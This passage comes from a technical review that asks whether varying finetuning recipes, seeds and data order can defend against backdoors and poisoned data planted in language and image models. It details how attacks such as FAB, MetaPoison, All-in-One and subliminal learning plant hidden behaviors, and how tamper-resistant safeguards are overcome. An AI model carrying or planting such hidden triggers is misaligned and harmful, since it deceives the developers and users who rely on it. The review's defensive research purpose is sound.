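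Scores on the victim's own task would help to separate these explanations. Gloaguen and colleagues report such scores only for unattacked models finetuned with the default recipe. Even these scores are a poor measure of learning, because finetuning lowered the score on the matching benchmark in nine of 16 cases across four models and four datasets. All four models got worse at the programming test HumanEval after training on CodeAlpaca, and the Llama-3.2-1B model used in the advertising experiments gained only 1.2 points on PubMedQA's test questions. The scores do show that finetuning changed the models, which was their purpose, but a PubMedQA score for every recipe would barely have distinguished a trained model from an untrained one. A math benchmark would have been more useful, since the default recipe roughly tripled the Llama model's score on it.

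In the absence of scores, some of the results can be partly explained by working out how much training each recipe involves.

**SGD** almost certainly failed to train the model. Suppose that the gradient, taken over all the weights together, has a length of 1. With a learning rate that falls from 0.00005 to zero over 2,000 steps, SGD can then move the weights by a total distance of at most

$$0.00005 \times 2{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.05.$$

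AdamW's first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, because its running averages have seen only one gradient and dividing one by the root of the other leaves just a plus or minus sign. For about 1.2 billion weights, this one step covers a distance of

$$0.00005 \times \sqrt{1.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.7.$$

One AdamW step can move the model more than 30 times as far as the whole SGD run. Even if the gradients were ten times as large, the SGD run would still move it less. Gloaguen and colleagues followed the SGD runs for 4,000 steps, and the advertising rate never reached 1%, but doubling the distance still leaves the model close to where it started. The SGD row is therefore almost no evidence about whether SGD would work as a defense. To test that, the victim would need to use a much higher learning rate, chosen so that the model learns its task.

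The results at lower learning rates are ambiguous because those runs may have ended too early for the planted behavior to appear. Gloaguen and colleagues report that it emerges after a few hundred steps. Added up over the run, a learning rate that starts at 0.00001 gives as much training as about the first 210 steps of the default run, and one that starts at 0.000005 gives as much as the first 100. A lower rate would still be useful to a defender if the model had learned its task by the end of the run, and it might have. The same group used a peak rate of 0.00001, with Adafactor and 2,000 steps, to turn the original Llama-3.2-1B, which only continues text, into a model that follows instructions.

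LoRA raises a similar problem, because part of its apparent protection may come from undertraining. If the test changed only the finetuning method, the learning rate stayed at 0.00005, which is low for LoRA. The Dormant Backdoor experiments used 0.0002 with LoRA, and so did Zhan and colleagues when they planted their *All-in-One* attack.

Linear and cosine schedules with **warm-up** both cut the PubMedQA rate from 43.6% to less than 19%. Undertraining is an unlikely explanation. The default learning rate starts at its peak and falls linearly to zero, and all three schedules have the same length and average half of the same peak, so their learning rates add up to the same total. The similar results for the two shapes suggest that warm-up made the difference, although there was no cosine schedule without it for comparison. One speculative explanation is that warm-up shrinks AdamW's first steps,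 which are otherwise large and depend on very few examples. Sufficiently strong random noise activates FAB, and a rough start to training might act somewhat like noise.

Adafactor and the doubled learning rate gave the most striking drops among the recipes that probably did train the model. Adafactor rescales its steps much as AdamW does, so at the same learning rate it should move the weights a comparable distance. The pattern across datasets suggests that these two recipes trained the model harder than the default did. CodeAlpaca gave the highest advertising rate with both of them and OpenMathInstruct gave the lowest, whereas CodeAlpaca always gave the lowest with LoRA, warm-up and the lower learning rates. OpenMathInstruct also weakened the attack most when training ran for 10,000 steps, cutting the rate by more than two-thirds. This would fit a behavior that appears as the weights begin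 to move and then fades as training continues.

There is also evidence against that explanation. At the doubled learning rate, the advertising rate stayed in the low single digits throughout the run, so the training would have had to overwrite the behavior almost as soon as it appeared. Three datasets are also too few to establish a pattern. It is still possible that these recipes avoided the behavior from the start.

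The warm-up results are therefore the best evidence that a change of recipe can weaken FAB without reducing the amount of training, but they are among the smaller effects in the table. The larger drops, which would make the defense more attractive, have the least certain explanations. Resolving this would require training with each recipe until the models were equally good at the task, then comparing how often they advertise.

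### Attacks on image models, with accuracy reported

Studies of image models usually report accuracy alongside attack success, which removes part of the ambiguity. Their results give the defense mixed support. Dormant Backdoor survived every change of recipe, even though the victim models learned their task each time.

Changing the finetuning recipe clearly worked against Latent Backdoor, a 2019 attack that relies on the victim leaving part of the model frozen. Jin and colleagues note that its success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the victim finetunes every layer, which is a common choice. They also ran the attack against a fully finetuned ResNet-50. The model had learned its task, classifying 92.5% of satellite photographs correctly, but the trigger produced the attacker's class in 2.3% of cases, about what chance would give with 45 classes. However, they didn't rerun the attack with frozen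 layers in the same setting, so the 99% comes from a different experiment.

Their own attack survived a change in the opposite direction, from full finetuning to LoRA. Against victims who finetune the whole model, as it was designed for, it succeeded on 54.1% of images of house numbers, with 97.4% accuracy. In a single run with LoRA, which trained only 2.5% of the parameters, it succeeded on 55.0%, with 96.2% accuracy. Both success rates are somewhat inflated because about a tenth of the images belong to the attacker's class anyway, but there is no sign that LoRA helped, although it cut FAB's rate by 80% on PubMedQA. Longer training may not help against this attack either, since the trigger still worked on 55.3% of images when the victim had about 200 times as many images as the attacker.

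These results don't show whether language models are easier or harder to protect than image models, because the attacks are too few and too different. The FAB results come from one behavior in one model with about a billion parameters. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't run the same tests on the jailbreak or refusal attacks, or on the much stronger attack on the Galician-language model. A recipe that reduces a weaker attack from 43.6% to 8.8% might leave much more of the stronger one intact. They also changed one setting at a time, so the results don't show whether two partly effective changes, such as LoRA and warm-up, would work better together.

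### The finetuning data can matter as much as the recipe

The choice of finetuning data can suppress a planted behavior as thoroughly as any recipe in the table. Finetuning on Alpaca kept FAB's advertising near zero even under the default recipe, so Gloaguen and colleagues left that dataset out of the recipe tests.

Jin and colleagues found a similar limit to their attack, and here poor training can't explain it. They prepared image models for a victim who would classify photographs of house numbers. When the victim finetuned on handwritten digits instead, accuracy reached 99.4%, but the trigger changed only 0.04% of predictions to the attacker's digit, compared with 45.2% for house numbers. Most of this failure seems to come from the test images, because the trigger also had little effect on handwritten digits when the models were finetuned on house numbers, changing only 1.1% of predictions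 to the attacker's digit.

*All-in-One*, from October 2026, shows the sharpest contrast. Zhan and colleagues designed that attack for changes such as rounding the weights, but they also tested it under finetuning. They attacked two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, preparing one to mention McDonald's and the other to answer in Chinese when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Before any change to the weights, the success rate was 1% for the McDonald's model and 0% for the Chinese one. The victim always used full finetuning with AdamW at a constant learning rate of 0.00001, on either CodeAlpaca or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives success rates in percent.

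| Steps | Advertising, CodeAlpaca | Advertising, WikiText | Chinese answers, CodeAlpaca | Chinese answers, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 71 | 5 | 93 |
| 200 | 0 | 73 | 14 | 94 |
| 400 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 57 | 0 | 87 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 88 |

The recipe was identical in all of these runs, so whether the behavior appeared depended only on the data. Zhan and colleagues leave open what kind of data activates the attack. The explanation may be the same kind of conflict as between FAB and Alpaca, since CodeAlpaca, like Alpaca, consists of instructions with normal answers, while encyclopedia articles do not. But CodeAlpaca is not always safe, since finetuning on it activated FAB's advertising in 47.2% of Phi-2's answers.

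A defender has limited room to exploit this dependence, because the task largely dictates the data. The dependence also makes it risky to assume that a recipe that worked in one case will work in another. At a learning rate of 0.00001, FAB never averaged above 4.8% after 2,000 steps, but 100 steps on WikiText at the same rate made the *All-in-One* model advertise in 71% of its answers. The two experiments differ in attack, model size and data, so they don't show which of these caused the difference, but the lower learning rate would not have protected a victim of the newer attack.

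## How much do seeds, data order and small changes of recipe matter?

Developers who publish a model may worry that others will finetune it to remove its refusals or restore dangerous knowledge. Some therefore build in a *tamper-resistant safeguard*, a protection in the weights that is meant to survive later finetuning. Like FAB's attacker, they have to settle on the weights before strangers choose the data and the recipe. Several independent groups have tested these safeguards with altered recipes, and their results help to show how long an engineered effect lasts when the finetuning differs from what its maker expected.

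### How two safeguards work

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, which is meant to stop a model from regaining knowledge that would help someone build weapons. They first train the model so that its internal activations on hazardous text resemble random vectors. Then they repeatedly simulate an attacker who finetunes a copy for 64 steps, and adjust the original weights θ to reduce

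$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The left term, averaged over the simulated attacks, is low if the finetuned copy still spreads its next-word probabilities as evenly as possible on hazardous text. The right term is low if the original model performs normally on ordinary text. This is nearly the same construction as FAB, including the shortcut of computing a gradient at the copy's weights and applying it to the original.

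Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous biological knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without the safeguard and 28.1% with it. After 26 different finetuning attacks, the protected model averaged 35.2%. The safeguard also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful questions and answers toward random noise in every layer, but doesn't simulate finetuning. In its developers' tests, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after finetuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

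### Repeating the tests with small changes

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the developers' tests on the published models. At first they kept the original code, data and settings, and ran each test five times with different seeds.

The original RepNoise code did not shuffle the finetuning data, so every run gave the same result. With shuffling turned on, the originally reported harmfulness was within the range of the five new runs. But at two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was about as harmful as a finetuned model that had never had the RepNoise safeguard.

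TAR's results varied in a similar way. Its developers had reported that two of three finetuning attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%. The original figures were again within the range of the new ones, so they were correct, but a single run could not show how widely the results varied.

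Next, they replaced the developers' training programs with one based on Hugging Face's standard trainer, keeping the same models, data and settings. Finetuning then overcame both safeguards more consistently, and a model with RepNoise was no better protected than an ordinary one. The known differences between the programs were minor, such as which parts of each example counted toward the loss. A defender listing the parts of a training recipe would probably leave out these details.

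The learning-rate schedule also mattered. One of TAR's original tests used a short warm-up followed by a constant rate, and its results varied widely. With a longer warm-up and a cosine decay, the same attack succeeded consistently. Qi and colleagues found that the protected model produced extremely large gradients in the first few steps, which probably damaged it before it could relearn anything. The new schedule mostly avoided this.

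Warm-up weakened FAB too. TAR shows that an engineered effect can depend on a rough start to training, though nobody has shown this for FAB. Both research groups also found that LoRA, which weakened FAB as well, largely overcame TAR.

### The seeds that did nothing

Tamirisa and colleagues found out why their own tests had missed the variation between seeds. The part of Hugging Face's software that sets the order of the data when several processors share the work had replaced their seeds with a default. As a result, their tests used only data orders that had also appeared in the simulated attacks used to train the safeguard.

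After correcting the error, they finetuned a protected model for 1,000 steps with each of five data orders. The safeguard held for about 500 steps in all five runs, but after that the results depended on the data order. They now say it resists hundreds of steps of finetuning, whereas Qi and colleagues quote an earlier claim of 5,000.

The safeguard therefore lasted almost eight times as long as the 64-step simulations, whatever the order. This suggests that order matters most when an engineered effect is already close to failing. FAB's results are consistent with that, since its success rate under the default recipe varied little between seeds. A defender who changes only the seed shouldn't expect much protection from an attack that succeeds by a wide margin under the default recipe.

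The error also shows that a defender needs to check that the random choices are really random. Five runs with different seeds would normally be good evidence that a result is stable, but if the software ignores the seeds, they are five copies of one run. The defender can catch this by recording the examples in each run's first few batches and comparing the records. People who never change the default seed have a similar problem, because they get the same order whenever they train on the same data with the same setup.

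### Longer training and wider searches

Two studies from 2026 extend these results to more safeguards and recipes. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) mainly changed the length of training. They applied six safeguards to four models and finetuned each protected model on harmful examples for three passes through the data, at three learning rates. An automatic judge scored the models' answers to harmful questions from 0 to 1.

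All 72 protected models were more harmful at the end of finetuning than at the start, by an average of 0.372 and a minimum of 0.022. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six safeguards made almost no difference by the end. The protected models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected one. One safeguard, VAA, kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the protected model was much less capable than the original even before the attack. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run, so we can't tell from their results how much chance contributed.

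They argue that these safeguards protect a model only near its published weights or along a short simulated attack, and that further training moves it out of the protected region. Longer training also weakened FAB, by amounts that varied widely with the victim's data.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched systematically over recipes for attacking 21 published models, five of which had added safeguards. It used nine attacks, most of which involved finetuning. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack, on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the unprotected model, but it also lowered the general ability score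 from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned two safeguards against a deliberately weak finetuning attack. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under that attack. Under the full-strength attack, no version of either safeguard kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested. A safeguard prepared for a narrow range of finetuning can evidently work well within that range and fail outside it.

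### Why a weak safeguard could still be a strong attack

These results support the idea behind randomized training, but they probably make the defense look better than it is, because a safeguard has to meet a much higher standard than an attack.

A safeguard fails if a single recipe overcomes it, because the person trying to remove it can train many times, test each model and keep the one that works. An attacker who plants a behavior benefits even if only some victims happen to use a recipe that triggers it. Suppose an engineered effect survives 80% of finetuning runs. Someone trying to remove it as a safeguard has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts and an 89% chance in ten, while an attacker using the same effect still reaches 80% of the victims.

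In the earlier notation for the defense, the safeguard's developer has to worry about the worst recipe in C, while the attacker cares about the average over p. TAR looks quite different by these two standards. Averaged over the 26 attacks, finetuning raised the protected model's score by only 7 points, leaving it about 35 points below the unprotected model. An attacker would have reason to be satisfied with a planted behavior that durable. The average somewhat overstates TAR's durability, because Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the attacks early on and added others as they found weaknesses, so they knew much of the test in advance. One of those weaknesses disappeared after they included the same kind of finetuning in the simulations.

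Someone who wants to remove a safeguard can also finetune directly on the material it suppresses, so each training step works against the safeguard. The victim of a planted behavior doesn't know what the behavior is, and finetuning on data about medicine or mathematics may oppose it only slightly. The victim also can't try 40 recipes and keep the one that removes the behavior, because that would require a test for an unknown behavior. How easily people remove safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how often an unsuspecting victim would escape an attack.

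### How the order of the data affects training

The order of the data can affect the result even if every run uses the same examples the same number of times. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explain this with an approximation for N steps of plain gradient descent:

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} H_j\,g_k$$

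Here g_j is the gradient for batch j at the starting weights, and H_j contains the second derivatives of that batch's loss, which describe how its gradient changes as the weights move. The sum multiplied by η is the same in any order. The sum multiplied by η² depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the batches before it, whose steps moved the weights and so changed the later batch's gradient.

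For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ that starts at 0. Batch A has the gradient θ − 1 and batch B has the gradient 3(θ + 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B moves θ to −0.23, while training on B and then A moves it to −0.17. With a learning rate of 0.01, the results are −0.0203 and −0.0197. A tenfold lower learning rate makes the total movement about ten times smaller but the difference between the orders a hundred times smaller. Since finetuning generally uses low learning rates, the effect of order should be small at each step. But the number of pairs of batches grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the effect can build up over a long run. The formula also leaves out higher-order terms and doesn't apply directly to AdamW.

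Shumailov and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could do by choosing the order of the training data. Their attacker has compromised the software or storage that delivers the data, but needs no access to the model. The attacker records the batches during the first pass through the data and trains a small stand-in model on them. On later passes, the attacker replays them in an order based on the stand-in's loss, such as from lowest to highest. In another version, the training program forms new batches for each pass and the attacker sorts those.

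The experiments tested four sorting rules and three batch sizes on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on AGNews, a set of news articles to classify by topic. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Normal accuracy (%) | Largest loss, recorded batches | Largest loss, new batches each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 90 | 15.0 | 1.6 |
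| CIFAR-100 | about 75 | 24.6 | 3.2 |
| AGNews | about 90 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Order may not explain most of the large accuracy losses on photographs with recorded batches. Training programs for images usually crop and rotate each picture at random on every pass, which helps the model to generalize. Replaying recorded batches also repeats the same crops and rotations. The attacked CIFAR-10 models classified over 99% of their training images correctly but only 75% to 80% of new ones, a sign that they had memorized the fixed versions. Isolating the effect of order would require replaying the recorded batches in random order, which the published comparison doesn't do. With new batches, the losses are close to the ordinary variation between runs, which is 1 to 3 points for the photographs.

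The attacker can do far more damage by also choosing which examples go into a batch together. Sorting photographs by their loss before grouping them into batches reduced the image classifiers' accuracy to roughly that of random guessing.

Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors without adding any poisoned examples. Their attacker works out how a batch of images with the trigger would move the weights, then looks for ordinary images that would move them in a similar way. A conspicuous trigger then worked on an average of 91% of test images when the attacker had access to the model, and on an average of 68% at best when the attacker had only a stand-in model. But this attacker can repeat and omit examples, so the experiment doesn't show that reordering a fixed set of batches can plant a backdoor.

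A random shuffle is extremely unlikely to produce one of these carefully chosen sequences, so a defender's main reason to care about data order is to make sure an attacker isn't choosing it.

### Who controls the random numbers?

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, and anyone who knows both can calculate the whole sequence. If a defender draws a recipe using a public default seed, an attacker may therefore be able to predict it. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) found that machine-learning software has no agreed policy for setting seeds, and that some of it uses a fixed string or the system clock. The paper notes that where security matters, the seed should be secret and come from a range too large to search. Operating systems already provide suitable random numbers, based on physical sources such as the timing of hardware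 events.

How much secrecy the defender needs depends on when the attacker acts. Someone who publishes a model months in advance can't know the second at which a victim will start training, so even a seed based on the clock would be hard to anticipate. An intruder in the training system could guess the clock time or replace the random numbers. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack that flips selected bits in a random number generator, which standard statistical tests rarely detect with their default settings. The defender therefore needs to know where the numbers came from, not just whether they look random. RNGGuard, a tool from Prabhu and colleagues, finds insecure random functions in a program's code and replaces them when the program runs, which slows the program moderately.

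Another precaution is to fix the data before choosing the seed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose this for a company that has to prove to an auditor which data it used. The company calculates its seed s from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,r\big)$$

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. The d's are the training examples, r is a 32-bit number that the company chooses, and the bars mean that the codes are joined end to end. The seed sets the order of the data and, when the company trains a model from scratch, its initial weights. The company can't design examples to suit a known order, because changing any example changes the order. But it can still try any of the roughly 4.3 billion values of r.

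This scheme assumes that the trainer is the one who might cheat, so it would need a change before it could protect a defender who finetunes a stranger's model. Suppose the defender calculated the seed from the published weights and a public dataset, and used it to pick one of ten recipes. The publisher could do the same calculation in advance, changing one weight by a negligible amount and trying again until it gave the recipe they wanted, which would take about ten attempts on average. The defender should instead fix the weights and data first, then draw a new secret number from the operating system. If other people need to check the draw, several parties can contribute to the number, as long as each commits to a contribution before seeing any of the others.

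Drawing the seed at that point prevents the attacker from fitting the weights or data to a known recipe or order, but it does nothing against an attack that works under most recipes and orders, or against poisoned examples that the model learns in any order. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss small additions to the data and backdoors made by small edits to the weights. A well-chosen seed also can't help if the software ignores it, as happened in the TAR experiments, so the defender still has to compare the batches the model received with the order the seed should have produced.

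## Does poisoned data keep working when the victim trains differently?

Poisoned examples affect a model only through the victim's own training, so changing the training procedure might disrupt them. How much it can disrupt them depends on how the examples work. A *plain poison* pairs a trigger with the response the attacker wants, like the doctored sessions of Boisvert and colleagues. An *optimized poison* looks like an ordinary, correctly labeled example, but it contains small changes that the attacker calculated on a stand-in model to push the victim's weights toward some other behavior.

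Optimized poisons should be more sensitive than plain ones to changes in the training procedure. A model that fits dozens of plain poisons has learned the backdoor, but it can fit an optimized poison perfectly without learning the planted behavior, because the poison's label is unrelated to that behavior. The behavior is a side effect of the gradients the poison produces, which differ between networks and change during training.

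### Poisons calculated on simulated training

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tried to make image classifiers label one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. They made almost invisible changes to some of the dog photographs in CIFAR-10's 50,000-photograph training set, left the labels correct, and trained the victim classifiers from scratch on that set.

In principle, this attacker has to solve the two-level problem that Goldblum and colleagues describe, in which every adjustment to the images calls for a full training run. MetaPoison replaces the full run with two steps:

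$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g(\theta, P), \qquad \theta'' = \theta' - \eta\, g(\theta', P)$$

$$P \leftarrow P - \beta\,\nabla_{P}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta'')$$

P stands for the poisoned images, g is the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned and clean images together, and η and β set the step sizes. L_adv is low when the network labels the bird as a dog. The images affect this loss only through the two training steps, so the attacker has to backpropagate through both. FAB's shortcut, which assumes that changes made before finetuning carry through it unaltered, would not work here.

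Two training steps are a tiny part of the victim's 80,000, and poisons fitted to a single network failed on new ones. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. After each adjustment to the poisoned images, every network trained for one more pass through the data, and any network that finished its schedule restarted from new random weights. In one test, these restarts raised the success rate from 51% to 60%.

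With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes. Huang and colleagues then kept the same poisons and changed the victim's training settings. Large changes to the learning rate or batch size reduced success only somewhat, as did random cropping and flipping of the images. They don't list the optimizer among the settings they varied. Poisons made on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on other architectures, but poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20.

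They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that did not disclose its model architecture or training procedure. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time, though this estimate is rough because it comes from 20 models.

The poison's effect does depend on how the victim trains, as expected, since poisons fitted to one network failed, but the attacker removed much of this dependence by simulating more variety. Success still depended partly on chance. In one test, the same type of attack with 500 poisoned images misled about half of 300 victims that differed only in random seed. As with the TAR safeguard, the seed mattered when the effect was already close to failing.

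*Witches' Brew* (2020), by some of the same researchers, dropped the simulated steps. Its attacker takes a trained network and alters the poisoned images until their gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would make the network misclassify the target. Shumailov and colleagues' backdoor uses the same idea with unaltered images. The method required little enough computation to attack networks trained on the full ImageNet collection.

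*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) was more encouraging for defenders. It tested several attacks under common conditions and found that their success depended considerably on the setup. Victims pretrained with SGD were harder to poison than victims pretrained with Adam, which the original tests of some attacks had used. Random cropping and flipping also lowered success. Some of the attacks relied on matching the internal features of one known network, so they were less robust than MetaPoison to changes in the training procedure. Later methods, such as sharpness-aware poisoning, are designed to work on victims whose training differs from the attacker's simulation.

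These are old results on image classifiers. Text is harder to alter invisibly, since an attacker can't change a word by 1%, and much of the research on poisoning language models has used plain poisons instead. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions one exception, by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025). That attack uses gradients to craft training text that teaches a model to answer a secret prompt, although the prompt never appears in the data.

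### Poisons that teach by example

Souly and colleagues pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a few simple poisoned documents, each with a trigger followed by gibberish. A hundred of these documents weren't enough to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

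The same pattern held when they finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. For n examples, of which m are poisoned, they fitted the equation

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\,m}}.$$

This equation gives a success rate of 80% for 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and 76% for the same 30 in a dataset of 100,000. Other equations might fit as well, but adding clean data evidently lowers the success rate only slightly once there are a few dozen poisoned examples.

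The learning rate matters more. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's finetuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. When they lowered the multiplier on the service's standard learning rate from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Mithridates, a method that searches for training settings that resist backdoors, makes use of this kind of dependence.

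An attacker who can contribute 20 examples would therefore do worse at a lower learning rate, but one who can contribute 100 would succeed at every rate in that range. Randomizing the learning rate only helps against attackers who can contribute enough examples to succeed at some rates but not at others. A lower rate would probably also hurt the defender, because a model that learns little from 20 poisoned examples may learn equally little from 20 rare but useful ones. Souly and colleagues didn't compare how well the models learned legitimate tasks at each rate.

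The learning rate schedule made little difference when the poisoned examples were scattered through the data, but it mattered when they all came at the end. With a constant learning rate, 100 or more late examples planted the backdoor effectively. With a rate that fell linearly to zero, they mostly failed because the model was hardly learning by then. When the poisoned examples came first, training on the clean data that followed mostly removed the backdoor. A random shuffle, which most people use, was the best order for the attacker. A defender who distrusts one source of data could train on it first and finish with trusted data, although anything useful learned from the distrusted source would presumably fade too.

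Plain poisons don't have to show the harmful behavior. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), each poisoned example is a harmful request with a trigger word, answered only with "Sure". After finetuning on about 50 of these, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters responded to the trigger by saying "Sure" and often went on to give harmful answers. The number of poisoned examples needed was about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The attacker doesn't need to know the training recipe, and Tan and colleagues used default settings throughout. GPT-3.5 also learned to say "Sure" but tended to stop there, so in this case whether the poison did any harm depended on the starting model.

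### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues described poison-like data that fits neither category. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and finetuned a "student" on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls, but it often named the owl as its favorite animal. An attacker could use this effect to poison a dataset without a human reader finding anything wrong with it.

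The training recipe makes a large difference here. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that favors cats. In the table, rank is the width of the LoRA add-on, and the penalty pulls the add-on's weights toward zero after every step.

| Student's training | Number sequences | Names cats as favorite (%) |
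|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 25,800 | 3 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 25,800 | 87 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10,000 | 62 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 10,000 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 128, with penalty | 10,000 | 78 |

LoRA and penalties strengthened the hidden preference, even though they limit how much finetuning changes a model. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that helps the student fit all the number sequences, whereas an unrestricted student can memorize each sequence separately. Memorizing gets harder with more data, and with 500,000 sequences even full finetuning passed on the preference strongly.

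LoRA also reduced FAB's advertising on every dataset. A defender who switches from full finetuning to LoRA may therefore gain protection against one attack and lose it against another.

The table shows close to the worst case for the victim, because Feng and colleagues selected the learning rates at which the preference transferred most strongly. They also tried the rates at which the model best predicted new number sequences, as a victim unaware of the attack might. Preferences for owls and dogs then hardly transferred at any rank, but preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks.

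The learning rate also explains part of a dispute about LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that middle ranks passed on preferences best and that full finetuning didn't pass them on at all. They used one learning rate for every rank, and Feng and colleagues showed that the lowest ranks needed a much higher one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found little decline between rank 8 and rank 256 in a model that handles images as well as text. Testing a new recipe without retuning the learning rate risks a similar mistake, as the FAB experiment with SGD also showed.

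Researchers also disagree about the effect of the optimizer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that students trained with plain SGD didn't pick up the preference. Those students fitted the numbers about as well as the ones trained with Adam, so undertraining doesn't explain the failure. Blank and colleagues think that a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominate SGD's steps and drown out the hidden signal. Nief and colleagues did get a preference to transfer with SGD by tuning it, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result.

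Results from Feng and colleagues could reconcile some of these findings. After 4,500 steps, training with SGD had transferred the preference from 100,000 different sequences, but not from 10,000 sequences repeated many times. Training with AdamW transferred it from the repeated sequences. This suggests that the optimizer changes how much data the attacker needs, much as the learning rate does for plain poisons.

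An attacker can also strengthen the signal. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replaced the teacher's instruction with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations and tuned to bring out the desired answer. With 10,000 sequences from such a teacher, preferences transferred under both plain SGD and full finetuning. When Feng and colleagues repeated this, the LoRA rank no longer mattered, although full finetuning still gave somewhat weaker results for two of three animals.

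Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but Feng and colleagues also repeated one by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which a teacher model passes a backdoor to its students. The teacher answers in French if a question contains a female name. The students learned to match its next-word probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences. LoRA students picked up the backdoor, most strongly at ranks 3 to 8, but fully finetuned students did not at any learning rate, even though they matched the teacher's probabilities just as well.

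A defender who changes the training recipe wants this result, where the student learns the visible task equally well but doesn't acquire the planted behavior. The result comes from one teacher and, for full finetuning, one seed per setting. The backdoor was still growing stronger in the LoRA students when training stopped, so longer training might have changed the comparison.

### Is another base model a stronger change than another optimizer?

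For subliminal learning, it usually is. A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let J be the matrix that says how the model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One plain gradient step that moves the student's outputs toward the teacher's changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and

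$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because a different matrix then takes the place of Jᵀ. It also doesn't hold with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step, yet preferences transfer very well with AdamW in practice.

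Blank and colleagues describe the teacher's instruction as a shift in the teacher's internal activations. Part of the shift has a meaning that other models share, while another part affects only the teacher's quirks, such as which numbers it tends to write. Filtering removes the meaningful part from the data but leaves the quirks, and a model with different quirks learns little from them.

Feng and colleagues finetuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

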